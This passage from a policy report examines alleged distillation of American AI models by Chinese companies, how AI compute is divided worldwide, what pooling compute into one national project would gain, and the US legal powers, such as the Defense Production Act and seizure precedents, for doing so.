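| Further training | Necessary | Optional |
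| Safeguards | Mostly lost, according to Anthropic | Present, but the thief can remove them |

Like a theft of weights, distillation leaves the copier without the developer's training methods and data.

### What the companies have reported

In January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models but declined to give details when asked for evidence, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

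In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had run a much larger campaign. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that it had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. The last column shows the resulting estimate for each company.

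| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |

These are large amounts of training material. Lambert compares them with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on. At about four bytes per token, the text that Moonshot and MiniMax collected would be roughly 0.7 to 1.6 terabytes, comparable in size to a frontier model's weights. An egress limit would not have stopped the two companies, because they received the text as ordinary answers to customers.

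The individual accounts would not have looked unusual either. Alibaba's alleged exchanges average about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic says it found the earlier campaigns through patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and near-identical prompts sent tens of thousands of times. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

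Anthropic gave fairly specific evidence about who was responsible. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, and the disclosure supports Anthropic's push for stricter export controls on chips. Anthropic also couldn't see what the copiers did with the answers or how much their models improved.

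### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges.

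The six companies allegedly reached the models through the developers' own services, cloud providers, and intermediaries that remove information about the customer. They used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around the American companies' ban on Chinese users. These resellers charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some of the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

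The advisory is most informative about methods and targets. It lists the American models that each company queried and, for most of those models, the skills the company was after. Much of this agrees with what Anthropic had published. The advisory offers much less support for its broader claims. It says distillation forms the "core" of these companies' development and is not merely a supplement. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but "billions of tokens" could be anything from a small experiment to a major source of training data. They also state that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, without estimating by how much.

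The public case for a Chinese state operation is much weaker than even the case against the companies. The advisory says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but it does not allege that Beijing ordered or organised them. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction and treats awareness as an inference. The agencies may have secret intelligence that supports that inference.

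Some details in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January. It could have used the newer models for later updates to V3, but then the advisory's dates for the copying would be wrong. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. These errors do not undermine the main accusation, which Anthropic's records independently support, but they are a reason not to rely on every entry.

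### Ordinary practice, breach of contract or theft

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures but also offered talks on AI. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). None of the six companies answered requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

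On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside specialists who found too little evidence for the accusation.

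Xian's timeline makes it very unlikely that Fable 5 was the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, but it does not rule out a late round of training on Fable 5's answers. MiniMax's one-day switch suggests how quickly a prepared company can start collecting such answers. The advisory repeated the allegation in September without addressing the timeline.

The Chinese government is right that distillation is common. The American agencies accept it as legitimate, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. A developer at Zyphra, an American AI company, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Zyphra also prefers distilling from models to paying people to produce training data, which is slower and far more expensive. But using fraudulent accounts to get around a ban is not ordinary practice, and the commerce ministry's argument does not cover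 it.

The legal case for calling this copying theft is less clear. The specialists Shen quotes argue that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Anthropic complains that the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is closer to breach of contract, possibly with fraud. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model". The American developers are also in an awkward position because artists, authors and publishers are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. Someone who copied a weights file from a company's servers would have no comparable defence.

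### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic says the rapid advance of the accused companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Most of the independent specialists think distillation matters less than that. At a House committee hearing on 16 April 2026, entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, testified that the campaigns were serious and the United States should prevent them, but that they did not fully explain Chinese progress. Chan (2026) argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to original work by Chinese companies. DeepSeek, for example, had found a way to reduce the computing and memory needed to process long texts, and Z.AI had adopted it. Chan also listed smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad among the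 likely reasons why Chinese companies are so close behind.

In a White House memo published a week after the hearing, Kratsios accused mainly Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation. He said that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he conceded that they do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

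Lambert attributes the limit to reinforcement learning, which now gives models much of their ability. In this training, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes up most of the compute. A copier can get tasks and grades from Claude, but it has to generate the attempts on its own chips. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* similarly describes copied answers as a way to get a model started, with the large gains coming later from reinforcement learning. Copying is also unpredictable, since answers from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse.

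DeepSeek is a useful test of the claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI development. It accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, and Lambert expected those exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4. In the spring, CAISI judged V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other American companies, or from Claude through accounts that Anthropic missed. Still, the amount a company copied from Claude is a poor guide to how good its models are.

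In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published in June, Kevin Xu, an investor who has visited most of the leading Chinese developers, argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax copy because they lack good training data. Developers inside large technology companies, he says, can draw on data from their parents' products. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba does not fit this explanation well, since Alibaba is one of those large companies and its alleged campaign was the biggest. Xu had acknowledged that such companies might also copy, but thought they had less need to.

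None of these specialists estimates how many months distillation saves Chinese companies, and Lambert doubts that anyone could easily do so. A good estimate would require training the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, and only the accused companies could make that comparison.

### What copying does to the value of a theft

Copying a model through its answers partly substitutes for stealing its weights. If a Chinese company would be twelve months behind without distillation but is eight months behind with it, a stolen model that it could use at once would save it eight months instead of twelve. Copying is also cheap and carries little risk beyond losing some accounts, while stealing weights would require a major intelligence operation and could provoke retaliation.

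The balance changes when a company keeps its best models to itself, because outsiders can't query them. Let *h* be the number of months the developer holds back a finished model, *d* the months a rival then needs to catch up using the model's answers, and *i* the months the rival would need without those answers. A thief who steals the model on the day it is finished, and can use it immediately, saves *h* + *d* or *i* months, whichever is smaller.

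With *d* at five months and *i* at fourteen, stealing a model saves the rival five months if the developer sells it at once, and eleven if the developer holds it back for six months. If the developer holds it back for more than nine months, the rival would match it independently before it could do so by copying its answers, so theft saves the full fourteen months. Withholding a model can therefore more than double the time saved by stealing that same model.

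Xu expects the loss of distillation to be a temporary setback for Chinese companies, because a Chinese industry could emerge to supply training data, as one has in the United States. That would lower *i* in the formula and limit the saving. The accused companies could also still learn from the older American models.

Partial defences against copying increase what a rival would gain by stealing the weights, as withholding a model does. The September advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. This would make copying less productive, though The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers. Developers could also hide more of the model's reasoning and check customers' identities more strictly. The better these measures work, the more reason a developer has to improve its security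 against theft.

Lambert doubts that leading companies will stop selling access to their models, because too much of their business depends on it. But they can sell one model and keep a stronger one for their own research. Chinese companies could then continue copying the model on sale. They would need the stronger model's weights, or an insider with access to it, to benefit from that one.

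## What pooling compute would add

A government that pools compute moves existing chips to the company or project it expects to use them best, so the gain depends on how the chips were divided beforehand and on how much of the extra compute the recipient can use.

### How AI compute is divided

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These estimates, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, come mainly from customs records.

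China's share is the less certain of the two, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide, so 5% is about 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million by then, most likely about 660,000. Including smuggled chips gives China roughly 7% to 13% of the total, so the 12% in *AI 2027* is plausible but near the top of the range.

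In the United States, the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build frontier models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own about 71% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and Google and Meta use much of their own for cloud customers and recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025. The last column divides those estimates by the 16 million H100-equivalents probably in operation then.

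| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of working world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

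The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI often has to infer the figures from electricity capacity or spending, according to its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The figures also count each chip's peak speed, which is a poor guide to its memory or its connections to other chips. The world total is uncertain too, because new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows for an installed total as low as 12 million, which would raise OpenAI's share to about 15%.

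No developer had the 20% of the world's compute that *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain, but the leaders' shares are growing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Much of the world's compute would then be concentrated in two companies before any government acted to pool it.

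### What more compute buys

A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model, run more experiments, or run more copies of the models it already has. Today's leading developers may not need many more chips for the first use, though it gets the most attention. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 14,500 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Those chips would amount to just over 1% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

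Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of the models it released. Researchers try an idea on a small model, then on a larger one, and drop most ideas along the way. With more compute, they can test more ideas at once and at a scale closer to that of the final model, where some ideas that looked good on small models fail.

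The rest of the compute goes to running models. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to answering its roughly one billion users. As models do more of the research, the compute that runs them also becomes a way to add researchers.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, which suggests that a government would gain more by giving them pooled chips for experiments than by saving the chips for one enormous training run.

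### Half a year of progress, gained once

The American plan in *AI 2027* would give OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute. One way to convert this into time is to ask how long better algorithms would take to have the same effect. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then multiplying compute by *k* is worth

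*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

years of algorithmic progress. For *k* = 2.5 and *g* = 6, that is 0.51 years, or about six months.

The result depends heavily on *g*. The older estimate, that the compute needed halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, amounts to about threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures something different: how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls, which is more relevant to a country that is catching up. The table gives this report's calculations for the American plan and for a Chinese project that goes from using half of China's compute to using all of it.

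| Yearly gain in efficiency | OpenBrain, 20% to 50% of world compute | Chinese project, half to all of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 months | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 6.1 months | 4.6 months |
| 16 times | 4.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 60 times | 2.7 months | 2.0 months |

The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the lead a project gets from the same extra chips. The gain also comes only once, because a project that keeps its larger share of compute stays about six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and converting compute into months gives no reason to expect that lead to grow. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the company would reach 2.5 times its present compute in about eight months without government help.

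The equivalence is rough, partly because Ho and colleagues measured training compute, whereas a government would pool compute of every kind. If OpenBrain used half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and put all the seized compute into research, its research compute would quadruple, which is worth about nine months at the sixfold rate. But OpenBrain could double its research compute without any seizure by cutting off its own customers.

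The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses how some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Part of the apparent improvement in software may therefore come from more compute. If so, pooling compute would be more valuable than the table suggests.

The conversion also treats compute and algorithms as separate, although algorithmic research uses compute to run experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a by-product of spending on compute. In that model, software cannot keep accelerating by itself once compute stops growing. If the model is right, pooling compute would speed up research as well as giving it a one-time boost.

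*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula that can estimate this second effect. In this formula, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. With the same labour and 2.5 times the compute, software progress goes about 1.5 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, overall progress goes about 1.25 times as fast, and the project gains three months of progress a year. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from algorithms at perhaps 60% to 80%, which would raise the gain to between four and five months a year. The gain would be larger still if the extra chips also ran AI researchers, because labour would then grow too.

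Tadepalli questions METR's finding that AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Once he accounts for growth in research compute, AI's share falls below half. That would lower the earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's research multiplier from 2.6 to less than 2, and it makes control over compute more important relative to having the best model.

### What China could gain

In *AI 2027*, the last step in pooling China's compute is from half of it to all of it. Real Chinese developers probably each have much less than half. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the best Chinese developer had only a tenth of the country's compute, complete pooling would give it ten times as much. At the sixfold rate, that is a gain of about 15 months, more than three times the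 gain from going from half to all.

Even complete pooling would not have put China ahead of the US. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. OpenAI devoted half of its compute to serving customers, so a Chinese state project could in theory have had about twice as much compute for research, but only by shutting down every other AI service in the country.

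Much of that compute would also be hard to bring together. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Huawei Horinger*), and China would need more than 20 sites of that size to match what OpenAI had. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. Beijing cannot move that into a domestic project, and Washington might be able to cut it off.

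Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by the rated speed of its chips, though their real performance may be lower. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. A project that combined Huawei's chips with smuggled Nvidia ones would have to maintain two sets of software. A stolen model could help with that, as Agent-2 does for DeepCent.

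### How large a national project could be

The usual model for a government AI project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and at its peak cost 0.4% of American GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American project that pooled chips and spent a similar share of GDP could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and at least 2,000 times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

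On the same assumptions as before, such a run would take about 29 million H100-equivalents working for 100 days. The United States had roughly 14 million at the end of 2025. If the world's stock tripled again in 2026 and the American share stayed the same, the country would have about 43 million by the end of the year. That would be enough for the estimated run, but training this single model would occupy two-thirds of the country's AI chips for more than three months.

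A government could now add more by deciding who gets chips than by spending money. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. That equals about 3% of American GDP, more than seven times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP at its peak. A new public budget of 0.4% of GDP, or about $130 billion, would be large for one company, since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. But much of it would go to outbidding other buyers for the same limited supply of chips.

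### The case for a single project

Competing companies repeat one another's work. If two companies each run 100 experiments, 60 of them on the same questions, they answer 140 questions between them. A merged project with the same compute could answer 200, or 43% more. Some repetition is useful as a check on results, but companies that keep their findings secret repeat failures as well as successes. Besides gaining compute, a merged project could combine the best methods of each company. If one company trains models more efficiently and another has better practice tasks, the joint model would benefit from both as soon as the teams shared their methods.

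The other main argument is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, and that the stakes are too high to let this continue. The public record does not establish that, but the companies' defences are too weak to stop a state. A single project would have fewer copies of the weights and fewer data centres to guard. If it served no outside customers, it could also strictly limit how much data leaves those data centres.

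This may not require a single project. In a discussion of Forethought's analysis, described below, one participant expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to RAND's fourth security level, and perhaps to the fifth. A merged project might also employ as many people as the companies it replaced, in which case there would be no fewer potential spies. A thief who got into it would also find all of those companies' best ideas in one place.

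### What would reduce the gain

The chips a government could seize are of several kinds and spread across many sites. Google relies mostly on its own TPU chips, while OpenAI uses mainly Nvidia's. Anthropic already uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so a good team can manage the variety, but Anthropic has had years to write the software. Slow connections between data centres matter most for a large training run, in which the machines constantly exchange updates. Scattered compute is still useful for experiments and for running copies of a model, which together use most of the compute, because slow connections matter much less when each site can do its own share of the work.

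Researchers are harder to reassign than chips. Some would refuse to work for the government or for a former competitor, and foreign citizens might not get clearance. Those who stayed would be less free to discuss their work under rules like those the SL5 standard proposes. Cutting off the losing companies' customers would also cut off the income that pays for their chips, unless the government paid for them instead.

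The formula Tadepalli uses shows roughly how quickly such losses add up, though the percentages here are only illustrative. If the project could use 60% of the seized compute, it would have 1.9 times as much as before instead of 2.5. If a fifth of its effective research labour also left, software progress would be about 1.18 times as fast as before the merger, instead of 1.5. If security rules then slowed the work by another fifth, progress would fall to 0.94 times the company's speed before the merger. The project would still get a one-time gain from the extra chips, worth about four months of progress at the sixfold rate, but a merger that stopped research for four months would cancel that gain too.

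This formula leaves out competition, which may matter more than anything in it. Competing companies try different approaches, and each has a reason to copy what works for the others and to attract their best people. A single project might use its compute on one wrong idea. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds it unclear whether the speed-up from combined compute would outweigh the added bureaucracy and lost innovation. One reader replied that centralisation would probably slow progress massively. Nobody has good evidence on the size of either effect, because no country has merged its leading AI companies.

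Forethought tentatively opposes centralisation anyway, mainly because one project would concentrate too much power. RAND also examines power, through eight possible futures that differ in how centralised AGI development is and which countries benefit. These futures are relevant to whether a government should want a single project, but not to how fast it would work.

Companies can get some of the benefits of pooling by renting compute from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, which is worth about six weeks of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate. The companies did not merge any staff, and xAI kept enough compute to continue building its own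 models.

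## What the US government can seize and what it has done

As far as the public record shows, the US government had not seized any AI company's compute by 5 December 2026. In 2026 it threatened to force Anthropic to supply its model Claude on the Pentagon's terms, shut the company out of military work, and restricted foreigners' access to two of its models. It also talked to AI companies about taking shares in them, but none of these actions moved chips from one developer to another.

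The table lists, from mildest to strongest, the measures a government could use to gain more control over AI companies and their compute.

| Measure | Legal basis | Main limit | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and exclusion from government work | Procurement law | The company can refuse the business | Used against Anthropic |
| Review before release | Agreement with the company, or DPA information powers | Collecting information is not a power to forbid a release | Reporting rule of 2023, since rescinded |
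| Export limits on models | Export control law | Covers foreigners, not Americans' use at home | Used against Anthropic |
| Shareholdings | Agreement, usually with public money | Price and consent | OpenAI offered 5% |
| Compelled priority for state orders | DPA, Title I | Companies can refuse orders for things they do not supply | Routine for weapons; DPA threat against Anthropic |
| Allocation of data-centre capacity | DPA, Title I | Required findings, few precedents | No known use |
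| Outright seizure | A specific act of Congress | Full compensation | No known use |

### Measures that leave the chips in place

Like any customer, the government can set terms when it buys AI and buy from another company if the first refuses. A 2018 law on supply-chain security also lets an agency ban a product from its systems, including those its contractors run. A company can lose a lot of income this way, but it keeps its chips and its other customers.

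Reviews of new models need either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how an order by President Biden used the information-gathering powers in Title VII of the DPA to make developers report on training, safety tests and model weights. President Trump rescinded the order. Anthropic has since promoted a draft bill that would let regulators block the release of the most dangerous models. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) criticises the bill's thresholds of a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

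Export controls affect a company more quickly. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Showing that technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a strict licence rule could disrupt the companies' work in the United States as well as their sales. The law may not cover customers who only send questions to a model. Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, does not regard that as an export.

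The government can also become a part-owner. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, largely in return for grants that Congress had already approved. Buying into a leading AI company would cost much more. In July, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for all DPA activities in 2027. A small stake would also give the government little say over who uses the company's data centres.

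### Priority and allocation

Title I of the DPA gives the president two powers that bear directly on compute.

Under the priority power, a supplier that receives a "rated" government order must fill it before its other orders and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon uses this power routinely. The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that nearly all eligible defence contracts include a DPA clause, and that the power has helped to produce the B-2 bomber and Air Force One. Applied to AI, it would require Anthropic or Amazon to serve the Pentagon before other customers.

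The rest of Title I gives the president much stronger powers. He can require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. Data-centre capacity fits this wording well, since it is both a service and a facility. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for government work, cap the amount that goes to a particular use, or take or stop a specific action.

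However, allocation has few precedents. During the Korean War the government used it to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian producers. The Conference Board counts no uses since the Cold War. Rozenshtein counts one, the redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but he calls these broader powers largely untested.

To use this power, according to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced AI chips would probably pass the first test, but the second would be harder to meet if the government could rent what it needed.

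By default, a company can also refuse a rated order for a product or service it does not supply. Rozenshtein adds that courts have become suspicious of officials who claim vast powers under vague laws. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein thinks the same reasoning could limit the DPA.

Congress may tighten the law. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and often do, so the bill would only modestly restrain a president who wanted compute.

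Most of the DPA also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the deadline from 30 September to 11 December 2026, as part of a stopgap budget. The president signed that budget on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

The law firm Haynes Boone explains that a lapse would not cancel orders the government had already placed. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that do not expire. One protects companies from damages claims when they obey a DPA order. Another lets competitors make agreements with each other at the government's request, with some protection from antitrust law.

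### Emergency powers and the steel mills

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main emergency economic law, would do little to help a president pool American compute. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, but can take ownership only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in hostilities or an attack against the United States. The president could therefore use the law to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips, but not to take a data centre from one American company and give it to another.

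A president might claim that being commander-in-chief lets him seize property without a specific law. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened production. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize industries in labour disputes.

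Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out what became the standard test: a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Under this test, the government would have a much stronger legal case for allocating data-centre capacity under the DPA than for seizing the buildings. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. A court could take that as a sign that Congress does not want presidents to have this power.

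Some narrower seizure laws remain, including one from 1948 that lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill an order for the armed forces. Congress wrote the 1948 law for factories and mines that produce "articles or materials", so it does not obviously cover a data centre that sells computing time.

Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use, normally the market price. If the government takes a business temporarily, it owes rent and sometimes more. During the Second World War the army took over a laundry in Omaha, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government also owed the owner for the customers the business had lost. An AI company could make the same claim if the government took over its data centres for a year.

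The amendment does less to stop the government from giving one company's property to another. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take private homes for a development that private companies would partly run. The Court accepted economic growth as a public use, and national defence would be easier to justify as one.

### How the government took over the railways

The closest American precedent for pooling an industry's equipment is the takeover of the railways in the First World War. By late 1917, competing lines could not move enough freight to the Atlantic ports. President Wilson took control of the railways that December, and his administration then used locomotives, freight cars and terminals as needed, regardless of which company owned them.

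Unlike Truman, Wilson had statutory authority for his seizure, because a 1916 law allowed the president to take over transport systems in wartime. In March 1918 Congress set each railroad company's compensation at its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The companies kept ownership of their lines and regained control of them in March 1920.

The railway takeover is a better precedent for pooling compute than the steel seizure, but it depended on a declared war, an existing law and a Congress willing to pay. The government also ran the railways as one system for all users, whereas in *AI 2027* it gives the pooled compute to a single private company, whose competitors would have good reason to sue.

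### Could the DPA carry out AI 2027's plan?

The plan in *AI 2027* would move about 30% of the world's AI compute from OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain and shut down their advanced projects. The Defense Production Act could plausibly give OpenBrain much of that computing time, but it is a much weaker basis for forcing competitors to sell their data centres.

The simplest legal route is the priority power. OpenBrain has a defence contract, so the government could rate that contract, and OpenBrain could then place rated orders with cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already rent out computing power, so they could not refuse on the grounds that they do not supply it. A government that favoured another developer could therefore take away much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, without seizing anything they own.

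The displaced developers might get no compensation. The DPA would protect the cloud companies from damages claims, and *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) would make it hard to claim from the government. In that case, a company had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the buyer because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.

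This route works less well for chips that companies use themselves. Meta, for example, uses much of its compute for its own services, so it could argue that an order to host OpenBrain's research was for a service it does not provide. The government would then have to rely on the allocation power. The size of the plan would also weaken the government's case in court. A judge who accepted a rated order for one cluster might not accept orders for 30% of the world's AI compute under a law that does not mention AI.

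The other parts of the plan are harder to fit into the DPA. The government could perhaps use an allocation order to make a company stop using its chips for frontier research, but no court has considered such an order. The word "allocate" does not clearly allow the government to transfer ownership. This problem does not arise in the scenario because the companies' leaders agree beforehand and accept token payments.

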